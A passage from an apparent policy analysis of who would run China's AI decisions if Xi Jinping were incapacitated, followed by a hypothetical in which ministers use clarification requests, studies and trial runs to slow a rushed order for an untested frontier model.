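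The rules would help only a little if Xi became too ill to govern. Under the state constitution, the vice-president, Han Zheng, would become president if the office fell vacant, but illness alone does not vacate it, and the presidency is largely ceremonial. The party constitution has no procedure for declaring a leader unfit.

Officials would keep making most AI decisions for a while under the authority Xi has already delegated. The table is inferred from the posts people held in late 2026.

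| Question | Who would handle it | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| May a chatbot open to the public? | The CAC, under Cai Qi | Very little |
| Which research projects get money? | The CSTC, under Ding Xuexiang | Approval for the most sensitive projects |
| Where should new data centres go? | The NDRC, under Li Qiang and Ding | Someone to settle a serious dispute with another agency |
| Should China accept an AI agreement with Washington? | He Lifeng could negotiate | Final approval |
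| May the army put a new AI system into service? | Zhang Shengmin and senior officers | A chairman to approve it |

Cai Qi would have the strongest position during the first days. Through the General Office and its guards, he could limit who saw Xi and who learned how ill he was. When Mao was in a similar state in his last year, his nephew Mao Yuanxin carried messages between him and the Politburo, and the other leaders found it hard to check what Mao had actually decided. If Cai reported that Xi wanted faster approval of new models, for example, Ding would have little chance of checking.

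Over several months, Li Qiang would probably become more important. He ranks second in the party, and in 2023 official reports listed both him and Cai as deputy heads of Xi's reform and national security commissions. The two men would need each other, because Li could chair meetings and Cai could get documents to those meetings. World Journal cited a Foreign Policy analysis that described the division of work between them as a way to stop either from becoming too powerful. The analysis described both as loyal helpers who were too close to Xi in age to be his heirs.

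That arrangement is useful to a healthy leader but would be awkward without one. If Cai wanted to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model and Li thought China couldn't risk the delay, the Standing Committee would have to decide by a real vote, perhaps for the first time in years, and its members might put off the question. Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette warned in a 2021 paper, *After Xi*, that his sudden death or incapacity could set off a struggle with no agreed way to end it. During such a struggle, leaders would want to avoid blame for an AI accident without looking weak towards the United States.

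### A risky order from Xi

Suppose in March 2027 Xi decides China must overtake the best American models before the congress. He orders the government to gather the country's most advanced chips for a single training run at one company, and to release the model by September without the usual tests. The head of the CAC fears the model will help criminals attack banks. The industry minister thinks the run will fail, and the NDRC's chairman doesn't want to take chips from other companies, but none of the three dares to tell Xi that he is wrong.

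The ministers could still slow Xi down, first by asking which company should get the chips and whether tests for political content count as "usual tests". Cai's office would have to answer or ask Xi, which might take two or three weeks. The ministers could then propose a study by outside experts. This is much safer than objecting, because a frightened minister can present it as an effort to make Xi's plan succeed.

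Drafting the joint order would give them another chance to delay, because every ministry that issues it has to sign. The CAC could insist on a paragraph about emergencies, and the NDRC could ask who would compensate Alibaba for its chips. Each request would be reasonable, but together they could easily add another month.

After that, the engineers would have the best excuses. Chips from different makers don't work well together, and few sites have the power and cooling that a cluster of this size needs. The ministers could begin with a smaller trial run and call it the first stage. By then it might be July, and the September deadline would be impossible to meet.

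| Method | Possible delay | How Xi could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for clarification | 2–3 weeks | Give a precise written order |
| Commissioning a study | 4–8 weeks | Set a deadline or refuse the study |
| Negotiating the joint text | 3–6 weeks | Let one agency issue the order alone |
| Starting with a small trial | 2–3 months | Send someone he trusts to inspect the site |

These times are guesses, and some of the steps would overlap. A total delay of three to five months seems possible if Xi isn't paying close attention. If he asked for weekly progress reports, the ministers might manage only a few weeks' delay.

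Xi knows that officials do this. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reported his complaint that his instructions are sometimes ignored or carried out wrongly. In the same article, analysts at the Asia Society said that Xi is dominant but not all-powerful. In January 2026 he also warned against "two-faced" officials who profess loyalty while defying orders, so a minister who delayed too obviously might be punished as well as overruled.

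The ministers would also need everyone else to cooperate. Susan Shirk argues in *Overreach* (2022) that officials under Xi often carry out his policies too zealously because they compete to prove their loyalty. A provincial leader might offer land and electricity within days. The founder of the chosen company might tell Xi that the company's engineers could start next week if the ministries stopped interfering. Xi could then end most of the delay by dismissing the industry minister and putting Ding or a trusted aide in charge.

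The property tax was easier to obstruct than a training run would be, because it needed the help of many city governments and would have cost their officials money. A training run needs one willing company and enough chips, and the company would have a lot to gain.

Xi could check the start date by seeing whether the machines were running, but he would have to rely on specialists to tell him whether the safety tests were finished. That would let the CAC's testers help the ministers by quietly continuing to test the model while the chips were being connected. It would also let the company tell Xi that the model was safe before anyone had checked.
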